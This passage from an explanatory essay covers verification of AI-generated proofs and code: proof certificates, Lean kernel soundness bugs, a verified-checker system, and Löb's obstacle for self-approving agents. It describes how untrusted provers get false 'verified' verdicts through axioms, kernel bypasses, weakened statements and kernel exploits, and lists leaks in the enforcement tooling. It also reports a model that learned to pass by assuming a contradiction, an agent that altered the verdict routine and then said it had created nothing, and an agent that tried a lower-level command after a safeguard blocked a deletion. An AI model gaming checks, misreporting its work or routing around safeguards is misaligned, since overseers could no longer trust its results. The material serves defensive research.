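To check x in step 5, the checker assumes not-x. Clause 1 then requires y. Clause 2 requires x or not-y, and both are now false, so the assumption was wrong and the checker adds x to the list as clause 5. In step 6, clause 5 gives x, clause 3 then requires y, and together these make clause 4 false. The first four clauses therefore cannot all hold.

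The solver has already done the searching, so the checker only goes through the named clauses in the order given and crosses out the alternatives that are false. A bad certificate should therefore lead only to a rejection. For example, if step 5 had cited clauses 3 and 4 instead, the checker would have assumed not-x, found that clause 3 already held and forced nothing, and rejected the step.

Some checkers get even this wrong. Philipp found that lrat-check, a widely available checker, accepts a final contradiction even if the clauses it cites don't conflict, or if it cites none. For example, clauses 1 and 3 are both true whenever y is true, but lrat-check accepts a one-line "proof" that they contradict each other.

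Queries about programs also involve numbers and equality, so their certificates need other kinds of steps. For linear inequalities, the certificate supplies a multiplier for each inequality, and the checker multiplies each one and adds the results. If a query requires a payment to be at least 241 euros and at most 240, adding the two inequalities with multipliers of 1 gives −1 ≥ 0, which is false. In Philipp's system, AI agents extended z3 to write certificates with such steps. Where z3 cannot justify a step, it marks the step as a hole, and the checker rejects any proof that depends on one.

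### How a false "verified" can arise

An untrusted prover can get a false claim accepted without exploiting a bug in the kernel or solver. Lean and Verus both let a programmer mark a claim as accepted without proof, which is useful while work is unfinished. A prover can leave such a mark in place or add an axiom, and if the claims it assumes are contradictory, every proof obligation follows from them. As an example, Philipp cites AlphaVerus, a system in which a language model writes Rust programs and proofs and improves them using the verifier's feedback. Without a filter against such shortcuts, the model learned to pass by assuming a contradiction. In AutoVerus, a similar system, a filter rejected 12% of candidate proofs as unsafe. A system that keeps whatever the verifier accepts will also keep shortcuts that pass, so neither case requires an intention to deceive.

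A claim can also be accepted without the kernel ever checking it. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, gives an example of a program that adds a supposed theorem to Lean's records while bypassing the kernel. The service's quick check accepts the theorem, but a stricter tool that runs everything through the kernel again from a clean state rejects it. The quick check is meant for cooperative users, and *AXLE* advises anyone handling adversarial code to add a strict checker.

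The prover can also change the statement it was asked to prove. False statements tend to cause trouble before anyone relies on them, because attempts to prove them fail. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory in Lean, three false goals survived several rounds of AI review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. When a statement is too weak, its proof succeeds, so there is no failure to alert anyone. Comparator prevents the submitter from substituting a different statement by keeping the original in a file the submitter doesn't control. The execution system designed by Ciliberto and colleagues generates each proof obligation itself and accepts no unproved assumptions.

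Software around the kernel can also fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. The company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting strings, which behaved differently when run than its logical definition said it should. The kernel was sound, but someone who relied on the displayed verdict would still have been misled.

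### Bugs in Lean's kernel

A soundness bug in a kernel lets someone prove False, a statement that should have no proof. Since every statement follows from False, they can then prove anything, including "this agent never lies". *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration that checked its results in Lean, distinguishes exploiting such a bug from proving False with contradictory assumptions, which people can detect by checking what the proof assumes.

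Researchers and AI systems found several such bugs in Lean during the summer of 2026. The release notes for Lean 4.32.1, dated 22 July (Lean, 2026), credit the first to Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol. Only malicious code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit this bug, so comparator was not affected.

According to Openwall (2026), a repository published on 25 July contained a purported disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, an independent reimplementation of the kernel in Rust. The bug in Lean concerned certain nested definitions of data types, and nanoda did not share it. But according to Lean's notes on the fix, Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean bug, demonstrated that one proof can exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, expected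 more such cases, since "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more routes to False, which Lean describes in its notes for version 4.34.0:

- The kernel's test for equality sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal. Its store of past results linked them anyway if both had matched a third expression, so an answer could depend on earlier questions. A crafted input used this inconsistency to derive False. An OpenAI agent built two exploits, and nanoda rejected both.
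- The kernel sometimes treated an ill-formed expression as though it were not a proposition, and skipped a safeguard as a result. Nanoda had the same bug and accepted the false proof. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, did not.
- The third fault was in the memory management of the software that runs the kernel. A counter could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Kernels built on other software were unaffected.

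According to its release notes, Lean 4.33.1 also requires a newer version of an arithmetic library, because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept incorrect results. Even a small kernel depends on the software beneath it. All three of Selsam's routes needed deliberately constructed input, so they pose little risk to mathematicians checking their own work, but an untrusted AI system that supplies proofs could construct such input.

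Running a proof through the same kernel twice doesn't catch these faults. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records that versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0 accepted a proof based on the equality bug, and that replaying the exported proof reproduced the error. Independently built kernels rejected the proof. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists three ways to gain confidence in a kernel: check the proof again with an independent program, keep the kernel small enough for people to inspect, or prove the kernel correct in a further theory. A further theory is needed because of Gödel's limit on what a consistent system can prove about its own consistency.

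Lean's developers have put most effort into independent checking. In May 2025, a member of the Lean community proposed an official checker that could judge proofs by AI agents. By late November 2026, Lean's public test site listed 36 checkers, written in languages from Rust to COBOL, though these included official builds and variants of the same program. The site gives them 97 invalid proofs to reject and 150 valid ones to accept. The official kernel, version 4.35.0, judged all of them correctly, while several other checkers accepted some invalid proofs. The fastest checker took about a minute of processor time to check Lean's main mathematical library, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel. A second check therefore takes little processor time, but the Collatz proof shows that agreement between two checkers is not conclusive when the prover can study both.

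### Checking the solver's work

Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, applied independent checking to program verifiers. His system trusts no component by default, including the AI agents that built it. The agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the proofs and code. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or proofs.

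For each certificate format, agents wrote a specification in Isabelle and proved that if a checker accepts a certificate, the solver's claim is true. Isabelle then generated a reference checker from that work. Other agents wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus against a line-by-line copy of the specification. If the company runs both, a false certificate gets through only if two programs with separate proofs accept it. The format for fixed-length machine numbers and floating-point arithmetic has only one checker.

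The system freezes each specification after review so that the agents implementing it cannot change it. An agent that finds a specification unworkable can report the conflict with evidence. Every finished program comes with a trust manifest, a list of what its users still have to trust. The manifest names each unproved assumption, each program that reads input, each routine that prints a verdict and each tool whose output goes unchecked, with a reason for each. A separate tool compares the unproved assumptions in the code with those in the manifest and fails if they differ.

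The design was still circular, because the fast checkers relied on Verus and Verus relied on z3. Philipp removed this circularity by requiring a certificate for every answer z3 gave while Verus was verifying the fast checkers. The reference checkers, whose proofs rest on Isabelle, also examined these certificates. Another program recomputed the last stage of Verus's translation and confirmed that z3 had received the right query.

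The system certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages. Two checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and the only checker for machine numbers accepted the other 16. Certifying and validating the queries took about as long as Verus's original verification. Seventeen of the packages were Philipp's own small examples or probes written by an agent, and the other three were the fast checkers themselves. The result therefore shows that the method covers the code it was designed for, but is little evidence that it would work on other people's programs.

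Philipp also tested answer-set programming, a method that searches for solutions to a set of rules. A security analyst can use it to look for attacks on a protocol, where a result of "no solution" means no attack exists within the limits of the search. Both checkers accepted 15,662 proofs from 15,693 runs, and the other 31 runs produced no valid proof.

Comparing other tools with these checkers and with independent methods exposed defects in three proof checkers and five solvers. One checker, drat-trim, read the number −010 as −8 and so found a contradiction where none existed. With default settings, z3 declared a satisfiable formula about finite sets unsatisfiable. Sundance, a new solver, ignored commands to withdraw an assumption. Given x = 1, then a command to withdraw it, then x = 2, it produced a proof that there was no solution. Philipp's checker for clauses accepted that proof because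 it was valid for the problem Sundance had actually solved. A checker therefore has to read the original problem itself, just as Necula's consumer recomputes the obligation from the code.

### Where the surrounding tools leaked

Philipp next tested whether a dishonest agent could obtain a false verdict. He first instructed AI agents to deceive the system, but their safety guardrails blocked the work or cut it short. One agent altered the function that prints the verdict before stopping, then reported that it had created nothing. Philipp switched to a fixed list of planted defects.

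The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, and the translation check stopped all 39 attacks on it. The ordinary tools that enforce the process leaked in six places:

- The block on editing frozen specifications covered editing tools but not ordinary shell commands.
- The search for unproved assumptions missed files with unfamiliar extensions.
- The same search missed an instruction split over two lines.
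- Tests that checked nothing counted as passed.
- No rule required the translation check, which ran only because the agents had instructions to run it.
- The routines that print the verdict could be altered so that a hidden setting made them announce "verified" for a rejected proof.

Philipp considers the last leak the most serious, because the user can see a wrong answer even when the checker is right. His fixes stopped every attack on the list, though he notes this doesn't show they would stop new variants. The protective tools also run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. One cooperative agent nearly got around a safeguard by accident. After the safeguard blocked it from deleting an old branch of the code, it tried a lower-level command that the safeguard did not cover, and a separate permission system stopped it.

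Verus's translation from Rust into its second intermediate language also remains on the manifest. Philipp knows of three bugs in this part of the version he used, each of which lets Verus verify a false claim. Certifying z3's answers doesn't catch these bugs, because z3 answers the mistranslated query correctly. The second checker helps because it was built without Verus. But nearly all the agents used the same AI model, so two separately written input readers, or a specification and its review, could contain the same mistake.

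Independent reviews by other agents found errors. The formal description of Verus's intermediate language failed four of its six reviews, although the system's own tests had all passed each time. In the fourth, the reviewer built a false proof that passed every check, because two programs read the same symbol differently.

People are responsible for the specifications, which total about 5,100 lines, including the copies for Verus. The agents wrote roughly 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. Freezing a specification prevents agents from changing it but does not make it correct. The specification for the clause checker requires only that accepted certificates be sound. A checker could secretly reject valid certificates when a particular trigger was present, or copy its input to an outsider, and still satisfy the theorem. The purchasing agent's reporting routine could likewise copy the company's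 ledger to an outsider, because the ledger rule restricts only when the agent may report a payment.

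## What logic allows an AI to prove about itself and its successors

Even a faultless checker can accept only statements that have proofs. Theorems by Rice, Gödel and Löb limit which statements can be proved and what a computer can determine about programs. Each theorem rules out something specific, and a designer who builds an agent together with its proof can avoid most of these limits.

### An auditor for every program

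Rice's theorem (1953) states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem covers what a program does, not how its text is written. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, as with "never sends a false report".

To see why, suppose a company owned an auditing program that always answered "honest" or "dishonest". Someone could then write this agent:

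1. Obtain a copy of your own text.
2. Run the auditing program on it.
3. If the answer is "honest", send a false report. If it is "dishonest", stop without sending anything.

The auditing program is wrong about this agent whichever answer it gives.

The first step is possible because a text can reproduce itself without containing a full copy of itself, which would need another copy inside it. An English example is the instruction: Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction again, because the words in quotation marks are the text to copy and the same words outside them are the directions for copying it. A program can do the same with a stored string and then pass the result, its own code, to any other routine.

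The argument applies only to an auditor that must decide whether every program is honest. A proof checker only has to accept programs that come with a valid proof and reject the rest, and a rejection does not mean that the program is dishonest. A designer can therefore choose a program that is easy to prove correct. The purchasing agent's ledger lookup is an example, because the proof of the ledger rule holds whatever the rest of the agent tries to report.

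Someone who receives a finished agent without a proof is in a worse position than someone who receives one with a proof. Any auditor that never certifies a dishonest agent will fail to certify some honest ones, and improving the auditor only changes which honest agents it misses. This is a good reason to require the submitter to supply the proof, as Necula did.

### Does a missing proof mean a hidden flaw?

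Strictly, Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. Real computers have a finite number of states, and Tegmark and Omohundro build an argument on this in *Provably safe systems*. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They argue that since computers are finite, a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, which a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find.

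The argument would fail without the assumption of finiteness. Suppose a program goes through every possible proof from the standard axioms for whole numbers, known as Peano arithmetic, and raises an alarm if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the alarm never sounds and no attacker can make it sound. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the property "the alarm never sounds" then can't be proved from these axioms. The completeness theorem does guarantee a structure that satisfies the axioms and in which the alarm sounds, but only after a number of steps larger than every ordinary whole number, which no real computer can reach.

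The argument holds in principle for a finite machine. A memory of 100 bits has 2^100 states, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If the environment model specifies where the machine starts and which states can follow which, someone could list every state it can reach. The complete list would either contain a forbidden state or prove that the machine never enters one.

But the list could be too long to use. A system with just 100 bits of memory, enough for about twelve letters of text, has so many possible states that a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to go through them all. When engineers say that a property has no proof, they usually mean that nobody has found one, which doesn't show that the property can fail.

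A good proof covers every reachable state without listing them all. Suppose a program's 100 bits hold two 50-bit counters that both start at zero, and each step adds one to both. Adding one to equal numbers leaves them equal, so the counters are always equal. This short argument covers about 10^15 reachable states. Designers can build programs around rules like this, but a program not designed for proof may not have one. Computer scientists widely expect that some safe finite programs have no short, easily checked proof of safety, although nobody has proved this.

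When programs have unlimited memory, no general formula can predict how long a proof might have to be. If one could, a computer could find out whether a statement had a proof by trying every string up to that length. It could then decide whether any given program eventually stops, which Rice's theorem rules out.

The completeness argument also applies only to the environment model. Radiation can flip a bit and put memory in a state that is unreachable in the model, so a proved property can fail in the world. Conversely, if the bank in the model can confirm payments that nobody requested, a property may have no proof even though the real bank would never violate it. The argument is still a reason for caution, because an attacker needs only one flaw and without a proof nobody can be sure that there isn't one.

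### Löb's theorem

An agent that acts on proofs may also need to reason about proofs, including its own and those of systems it builds. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional theories of rational action place the agent outside its environment, where it never has to reason about itself. The purchasing agent is inside its environment, because it is one of the programs on the company's own computers.

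Let T be a proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, such as the logic behind Lean. Logicians give every sentence and every proof a number, which turns "T proves A" into a statement about numbers that T itself can express. They write it □A. The formula □A → A then means "if T proves A, then A is true", and T is sound if this holds for every A. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, states:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

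In other words, T can confirm that its proofs of A are reliable only if it can prove A anyway. The derivation uses three facts:

- (a) If T proves A, then T proves □A. Checking a finished proof is a finite calculation, and T can reproduce any finite calculation.
- (b) T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because a proof of A → B and a proof of A combine into a proof of B.
- (c) T proves □A → □□A. This is fact (a), proved within T.

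Sentences can refer to themselves by the same trick that programs use, so there is a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → A, or "if T proves L, then A". Now suppose that T proves □A → A. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → A), from the definition of L
2. □L → □(□L → A), from line 1 by (a) and (b)
3. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 2 by (b)
4. □L → □□L, by (c)
5. □L → □A, from lines 3 and 4
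6. □L → A, from line 5 and the assumption
7. L, because L is equivalent to line 6
8. □L, from line 7 by (a)
9. A, from lines 6 and 8

If A is the false statement 0 = 1, then □A → A means that T never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

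The theorem separates honesty from truthfulness, two of the properties that Evans and colleagues defined. Suppose an agent searches through all proofs in T and asserts whatever it finds proved, and we count what it has proved as its beliefs. T can prove that this agent is honest, because the agent's code lets it assert only what it has proved. But T can't prove that the agent is truthful, since that would require proving □A → A for every A.

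### Approving a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which can in turn approve others. They compared the result to a repeating pattern of tiles.

Suppose the purchasing agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It designs a faster successor that follows the same rule, and tries to prove that the successor will never do anything unsafe:

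1. The successor takes action b only if it has a proof in T that b is safe. This follows from its code.
2. So if the successor takes action b, then □(b is safe).
3. Therefore b is safe.

The last step needs □(b is safe) → (b is safe). By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it can also prove safe directly. The agent would therefore have to prove every possible action of its successor safe in advance, which would defeat the purpose of building a successor that can find actions the agent would not have found. Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of reasoning about a successor Vingean reflection, and their *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists it among the problems of designing highly reliable agents. An agent that rewrites its own code faces the same obstacle, because the rewritten version is a successor.

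The obstacle doesn't prevent every proof that an agent might attempt about itself or its successors.

| What the agent tries to prove | Example | Can T prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A property of its present code | "My reporting routine sends no report without a matching entry." | Yes, if the code has the property and a proof is short enough to find. The agent's code is a text like any other. |
| A property of a successor's code | "The new routine looks up the entry before every report." | Yes, on the same terms, unless the property depends on the successor's proofs being correct. |
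| Its own trustworthiness as a reasoner | "Whatever I prove in T is true." | No, if T is consistent. |

An agent can prove that its successor will obey the ledger rule, because the rule depends on a lookup and not on anything the successor proves. The obstacle arises when the successor is allowed to do anything it can prove safe, a freedom that a highly capable agent would need.

### Ways round the obstacle

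One remedy is to give each successor a weaker proof system. T can't prove its own soundness, but a stronger system can, such as T plus an axiom that T is sound. An agent that starts ten levels above T can approve a successor nine levels above T, and so on down to T, where the series ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to continue the series forever without any agent falling below a fixed strength. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) calls these constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor", and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

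Another remedy is for the successor to hand over its proofs. Weaver describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the same system. The assistant reports that it has proved A, a statement that would permit the machine to act. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within the system, but the report establishes only that A is provable (□A), and the machine can't conclude A from that. If the assistant supplies the proof itself, the machine can check it line by line and then act. Proof-carrying code works this way, so Löb's theorem doesn't affect it. The drawback is that every action needs a proof short enough to write down. Weaver notes that a machine might have a short proof that a proof of A exists, while the proof of A itself is astronomically long.

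The designer could avoid that drawback by changing the machine's instructions so that □A permits whatever A permits. Weaver shows that this solves the problem of the assistant and the problem of the long proof, but other problems remain. For example, the machine might prove "A is true or T proves A" without being able to prove either half. The instructions would permit the action if the machine proved either half, but they don't permit it on the basis of the combined statement.

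A similar problem arises when the machine needs a condition to hold for every number n. It may be able to prove that T proves the condition for each n without being able to prove that the condition holds for every n. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a better system could always take this last step. Weaver proves that none can, using the condition "n is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1". T can prove that it proves every case, because a finite check confirms the condition unless n is the number of such a proof, in which case T is inconsistent and proves everything. A system that could then conclude that the condition holds for every n would have proved its own consistency.

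Weaver's own solution adds the concept of an assertible statement, meaning one that has a perfect rational justification. In his system, A implies that A is assertible, but the reverse is not an axiom. The system can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and the designer lets the AI do anything on the basis of "A is assertible" that it could do on the basis of A. This resolves all four problems. However, for statements about assertibility, the system drops the rule that every statement is either true or false. It also never proves that its theorems are true, so the designer has to decide that assertibility is good enough to act on. Weaver proves that if the underlying axioms are true, no false statement of arithmetic is provably assertible. If the axioms are merely consistent, false statements such as 0 = 1 can be provably assertible.

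A successor that acts independently needs more than this. Weaver gives each agent in the series a degree of assertibility that its actions must meet, and each degree is exactly one lower than the last. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, so the degrees have no definite values. He also suggests a simpler arrangement where the successor may prove theorems but not act. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change.

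*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead weakens the logic of belief. Its agents never believe contradictions, but they don't always know what they know. The belief logic has no counterpart to fact (c), so the derivation of Löb's theorem fails at line 4. It also has no rule that whatever an agent believes is true, so the agent still has no general assurance about its own beliefs. The logic may describe human-like agents well, but it provides no way to remove fact (c) from a proof system like Lean's, where the fact follows from arithmetic.

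Other researchers drop the requirement of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The agents it describes take the action with the best expected result, judged as if they were committing to it before knowing what situation they would face. The paper sketches proofs that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

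The assumptions are strong. In the most developed result, each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and the environment must not reward or punish the agent for how it thinks. The agent must also value its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew which choice was best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that the agent has no reason to change, so an agent that starts out dishonest has no reason to become honest.

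*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests an approach based on heuristic arguments, which support an estimate without proving it. An estimator might revise its estimate when given evidence that an argument for some conclusion exists, even if it isn't given the argument itself. Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent this kind of self-trust, but nobody has built such an estimator. Its conclusions would also be estimates, which a further argument could overturn.

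### When a person does the checking

The company's auditor can reason outside T. A person can believe that T is sound because mathematicians have used its axioms for decades without finding a contradiction, or because a stronger system proves T sound. That is an extra assumption, but people already make it whenever they rely on a theorem checked in Lean.

The assumption that T is sound can cover any number of successors. Suppose every agent in a series can only take actions for which a fixed checker has accepted a proof of safety in T, or build other agents with the same restriction. A person who assumes that T is sound can conclude that every action in the series is safe within the environment model, because every action has a proof. The agents can't prove this in T, but they don't need to. This arrangement requires that T and the checker never change. For a successor to use a stronger proof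 system, a person has to decide whether that system is also sound.

Löb's obstacle therefore matters much less when people check proofs supplied by AI systems than when AI systems approve their own successors. Demski and colleagues also distinguish the problem of human trust in AI from that of an AI system's trust in its later versions, and consider human trust perhaps the more important problem. The obstacle would return if people let AI systems approve new proof systems, for example because agents were redesigning themselves faster than anyone could review the changes.

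A proof in T that T is sound would not help the auditor, because T can prove its own soundness only if it is inconsistent. If T is consistent, it cannot prove even its own consistency. If an agent supplied such a proof and the checker was working correctly, the auditor should conclude that T is inconsistent and stop relying on anything proved in it, since an inconsistent system proves every statement.

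## Agents written as ordinary verified programs

A developer can still write a program and its proof together despite these theorems. Tegmark and Omohundro propose deploying only verified code of this kind, not the neural network. The plan's usefulness depends on how much code AI can verify with reasonable resources and how much of an agent's work ordinary code can do.

### From an intention to a checked program

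ML-KEM, a standard method by which two computers agree on a secret key, constantly needs the remainder of a number after division by 3,329. Division is slow, so programmers use a shortcut that needs only multiplication, a shift of bits and subtraction. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verify a simplified version of such a function from SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. The work has six steps:

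1. Intent: someone wants a fast function that gives the remainder of x after division by 3,329.
2. Specification: if x is below 6,658, which is twice 3,329, the function finishes without an error and returns that remainder.
3. Code: multiply x by 1,290,168, divide by 2^32 and drop the fraction. Multiply the result by 3,329 and subtract it from x. For x = 5,000 the first line gives 1, and 5,000 − 3,329 = 1,671.
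4. Proof: a tool called Aeneas translates the code from Rust into Lean, where every operation that might fail becomes a separate step. Lean's automation works through the routine steps and leaves three facts to prove. The second multiplication must fit into 64 bits, the subtraction must not go below zero, and the result must be the remainder.
5. Check: Lean's kernel checks the finished proof.
6. Review: a person reads the specification and decides whether it expresses the intent.

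The limit on x in the specification is easy to overlook. The shortcut works for every x up to 2,173,835, so a programmer who tested the first million numbers would see no error. At 2,173,836, rounding makes the quotient one too large, the subtraction goes below zero, and the program fails. The limit requires every function that calls this one to prove that it passes a number below 6,658.

AI agents can do the third and fourth steps without anyone having to trust them, as long as they can't change the specification. *Maestro*, a system of cooperating agents for Lean, uses one agent to write code and another to prove it. *Maestro* (2026) reproduces the coding agent's instructions, which allow edits only between certain markers and forbid changes to the specification or the theorem. They also ban axioms and tell the agent not to slow the program down just to make its proof easier.

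The specification is harder to delegate. Ho and colleagues had an advantage because a public standard already sets out what ML-KEM must do. They translated the standard's pseudocode into Lean almost line by line, so that reviewers could compare the two, and ran the translation on official test values. They also proved that the standard's procedure performs the intended mathematical operation. No such standard exists for an honest purchasing agent, so its developers would have to write one first.

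### Signal's encryption

In November 2026, Google DeepMind took this route with part of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe in *AlphaProof Code: Verifying Signal's Security at the Machine-Code Level* how they used a team of AI agents to verify this code.

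They worked on compiled code for AArch64, a family of processors common in phones, rather than on source code. This means people don't have to trust the compiler, but they do have to trust a formal description of what each processor instruction does. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that agents wrote this description first, along with definitions of memory, system calls and the way Linux runs a program. People and agents then drafted the security specifications together, and human experts reviewed each one.

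Other agents, which ran on Gemini 4 Carbon, wrote the proofs. About 1.2 million lines of Lean deal with the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million show that the machine instructions carry out the protocol. Together, these 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which is still a lot to read. (The summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower figure of over three million.) The work took four weeks.

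The proofs cover PQXDH, the handshake that starts a conversation, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys as the conversation goes on. They establish these properties:

- handshake secrecy: an outsider can't learn the secret that the two parties agree on;
- authentication: a message comes from the person it appears to come from;
- forward secrecy: someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages;
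- post-compromise security: once an intruder loses access to a device, later messages become private again.

Each of these holds only against a certain kind of attacker. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs, which model an attacker as any program with limited time, cover attackers with ordinary computers. Handshake secrecy against a future quantum computer has only a symbolic proof. Symbolic proofs assume that nobody can break the encryption without the key, so they would miss an attack on the encryption itself.

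This also assumes that the basic cryptographic operations are sound. Libnanews' *Signal* explains that the proof represents them by contracts, which state what each operation should do without proving that it does. Ho and colleagues have verified operations of this sort, but in Microsoft's library, so their proof doesn't cover the operations assumed here.

Much of Signal lies outside the proof. The researchers linked libsignal to a small command-line program that sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages. They did not cover key generation, the rest of the library, or the phone app. Tom's Hardware points out that this sort of proof would probably not reveal code added to the app to copy messages before encryption.

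After the proofs were finished, agents audited them and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review. The kernel had already checked every proof, so the reviewers looked for faults in the theorem statements and definitions. But the agents chose the passages, so if they missed a bad definition, people could have seen it only during the earlier review of the specifications.

The researchers also put two old, long-repaired bugs back into test versions of the program, and in both cases the agents produced a checked proof that the program violated a security theorem. That is much stronger evidence than a failure to find a proof, but the test was small, used bugs the researchers already knew about, and doesn't measure how many kinds of fault the specifications would let through. The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the current code, according to a Wired report quoted in Schneier's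 *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026).

Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that Signal had already verified smaller parts of the code before DeepMind's work. That earlier verification is part of Signal Shot, a public project that Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the developers of Lean launched in April 2026 to verify the protocol and eventually the whole app. Like Ho and colleagues, Signal Shot uses Aeneas to translate the Rust source into Lean. Its proofs will be closer to the code that programmers read and change, but anyone who relies on them will also have to trust Aeneas and the Rust compiler.

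Chaudhuri and colleagues write that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". Chaudhuri also told Wired that the team doesn't want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs, because it would then be taking exams it had set itself (remarks reproduced in Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*).

### What proofs cost before and after AI

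Two earlier projects show how much work this used to take. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and devices. In 2009 its developers completed a proof in Isabelle that about 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. Tom's Hardware puts the effort at twenty years, which must mean person-years, because a team finished the work much sooner. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof in Rocq that the machine-level program it produces does only what the original program allows. CompCert's first version took about three person-years over five years, according to *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

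Wang and colleagues have moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean. One expert directed AI agents working in parallel and finished the main work in about six weeks. Of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents, nearly nine in ten were about organising the work, and only three gave technical direction. The agents had an existing proof to follow, so their speed is weaker evidence about new software than it first appears. They could not simply copy the proof, though, because Rocq and Lean differ in their logic, libraries and tactics.

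The agents translated all the definitions and theorem statements first and left most proofs for later. The whole translation compiled, but when other agents compared it with the original, they found that 1,091 theorem statements had become "True". Lean would have accepted a one-line proof of each. Wang and colleagues went through 11 rounds of review and repair before most of the proof work began, and the finished port meets all 4,908 of its obligations without additional axioms.

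Even the correct theorem applies only when the compiler succeeds, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran the compiler on test programs and compared its intermediate output with the original compiler's on more than 18,000 programs. They found no differences, which supports the translation but does not prove it correct.

| Project | What the proof covers | Length of the proof | Reported effort |
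|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, first proof | about 8,700 lines of C | about 200,000 lines of Isabelle | about 20 person-years |
| CompCert, first version | a C compiler | 42,000 lines of Rocq, with the compiler itself | about 3 person-years |
| CompCert in Lean | the same compiler, later version | 4,908 obligations | about 6 weeks, one expert with AI agents |
| SymCrypt | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 lines of Lean, with specifications | no total given |
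| AlphaProof Code | a compiled program for two-person Signal conversations | about 6.5 million lines of Lean | 4 weeks, team size and cost not given |

AI has made proofs quicker to write, but not shorter. SymCrypt has about 14 lines of Lean for each line of Rust, and seL4 had over 20 lines of Isabelle for each line of C. At the start of their project, Ho and colleagues needed about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM. They now need about a week of an agent's work and a few days of human review to specify, write and verify another whole algorithm. Better tools account for part of the speedup, so they don't estimate how much time AI saved. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that verifying a component of the programming language Move took 27 working days with AI, against an estimated five to six months without it.

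Google would not tell Wired what the Signal project cost, according to Infobae. The work took four weeks, but the number of agents is unstated, so a company deciding whether to verify its own purchasing software can't use the project to estimate a budget. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* quotes Chaudhuri as saying there is "a long distance to go" before the method could extend to all software.

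Success rates on standard problems have also risen. In vericoding, AI writes both a program and its proof from a formal specification. Tegmark reported a 27% success rate for vericoding in Lean in 2025. Logical Intelligence now claims that its *Aleph prover* scores 100% on Verina, a set of Lean verification problems, and credits a competitor's system with 96.8%. The company is reporting on its own product, and Tegmark's figure comes from a different set of problems, so the difference between 27% and 100% does not measure progress. Such problems are also short and come with a specification, which took much of the human effort in the projects in the table.

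### The scaffold and the judgement

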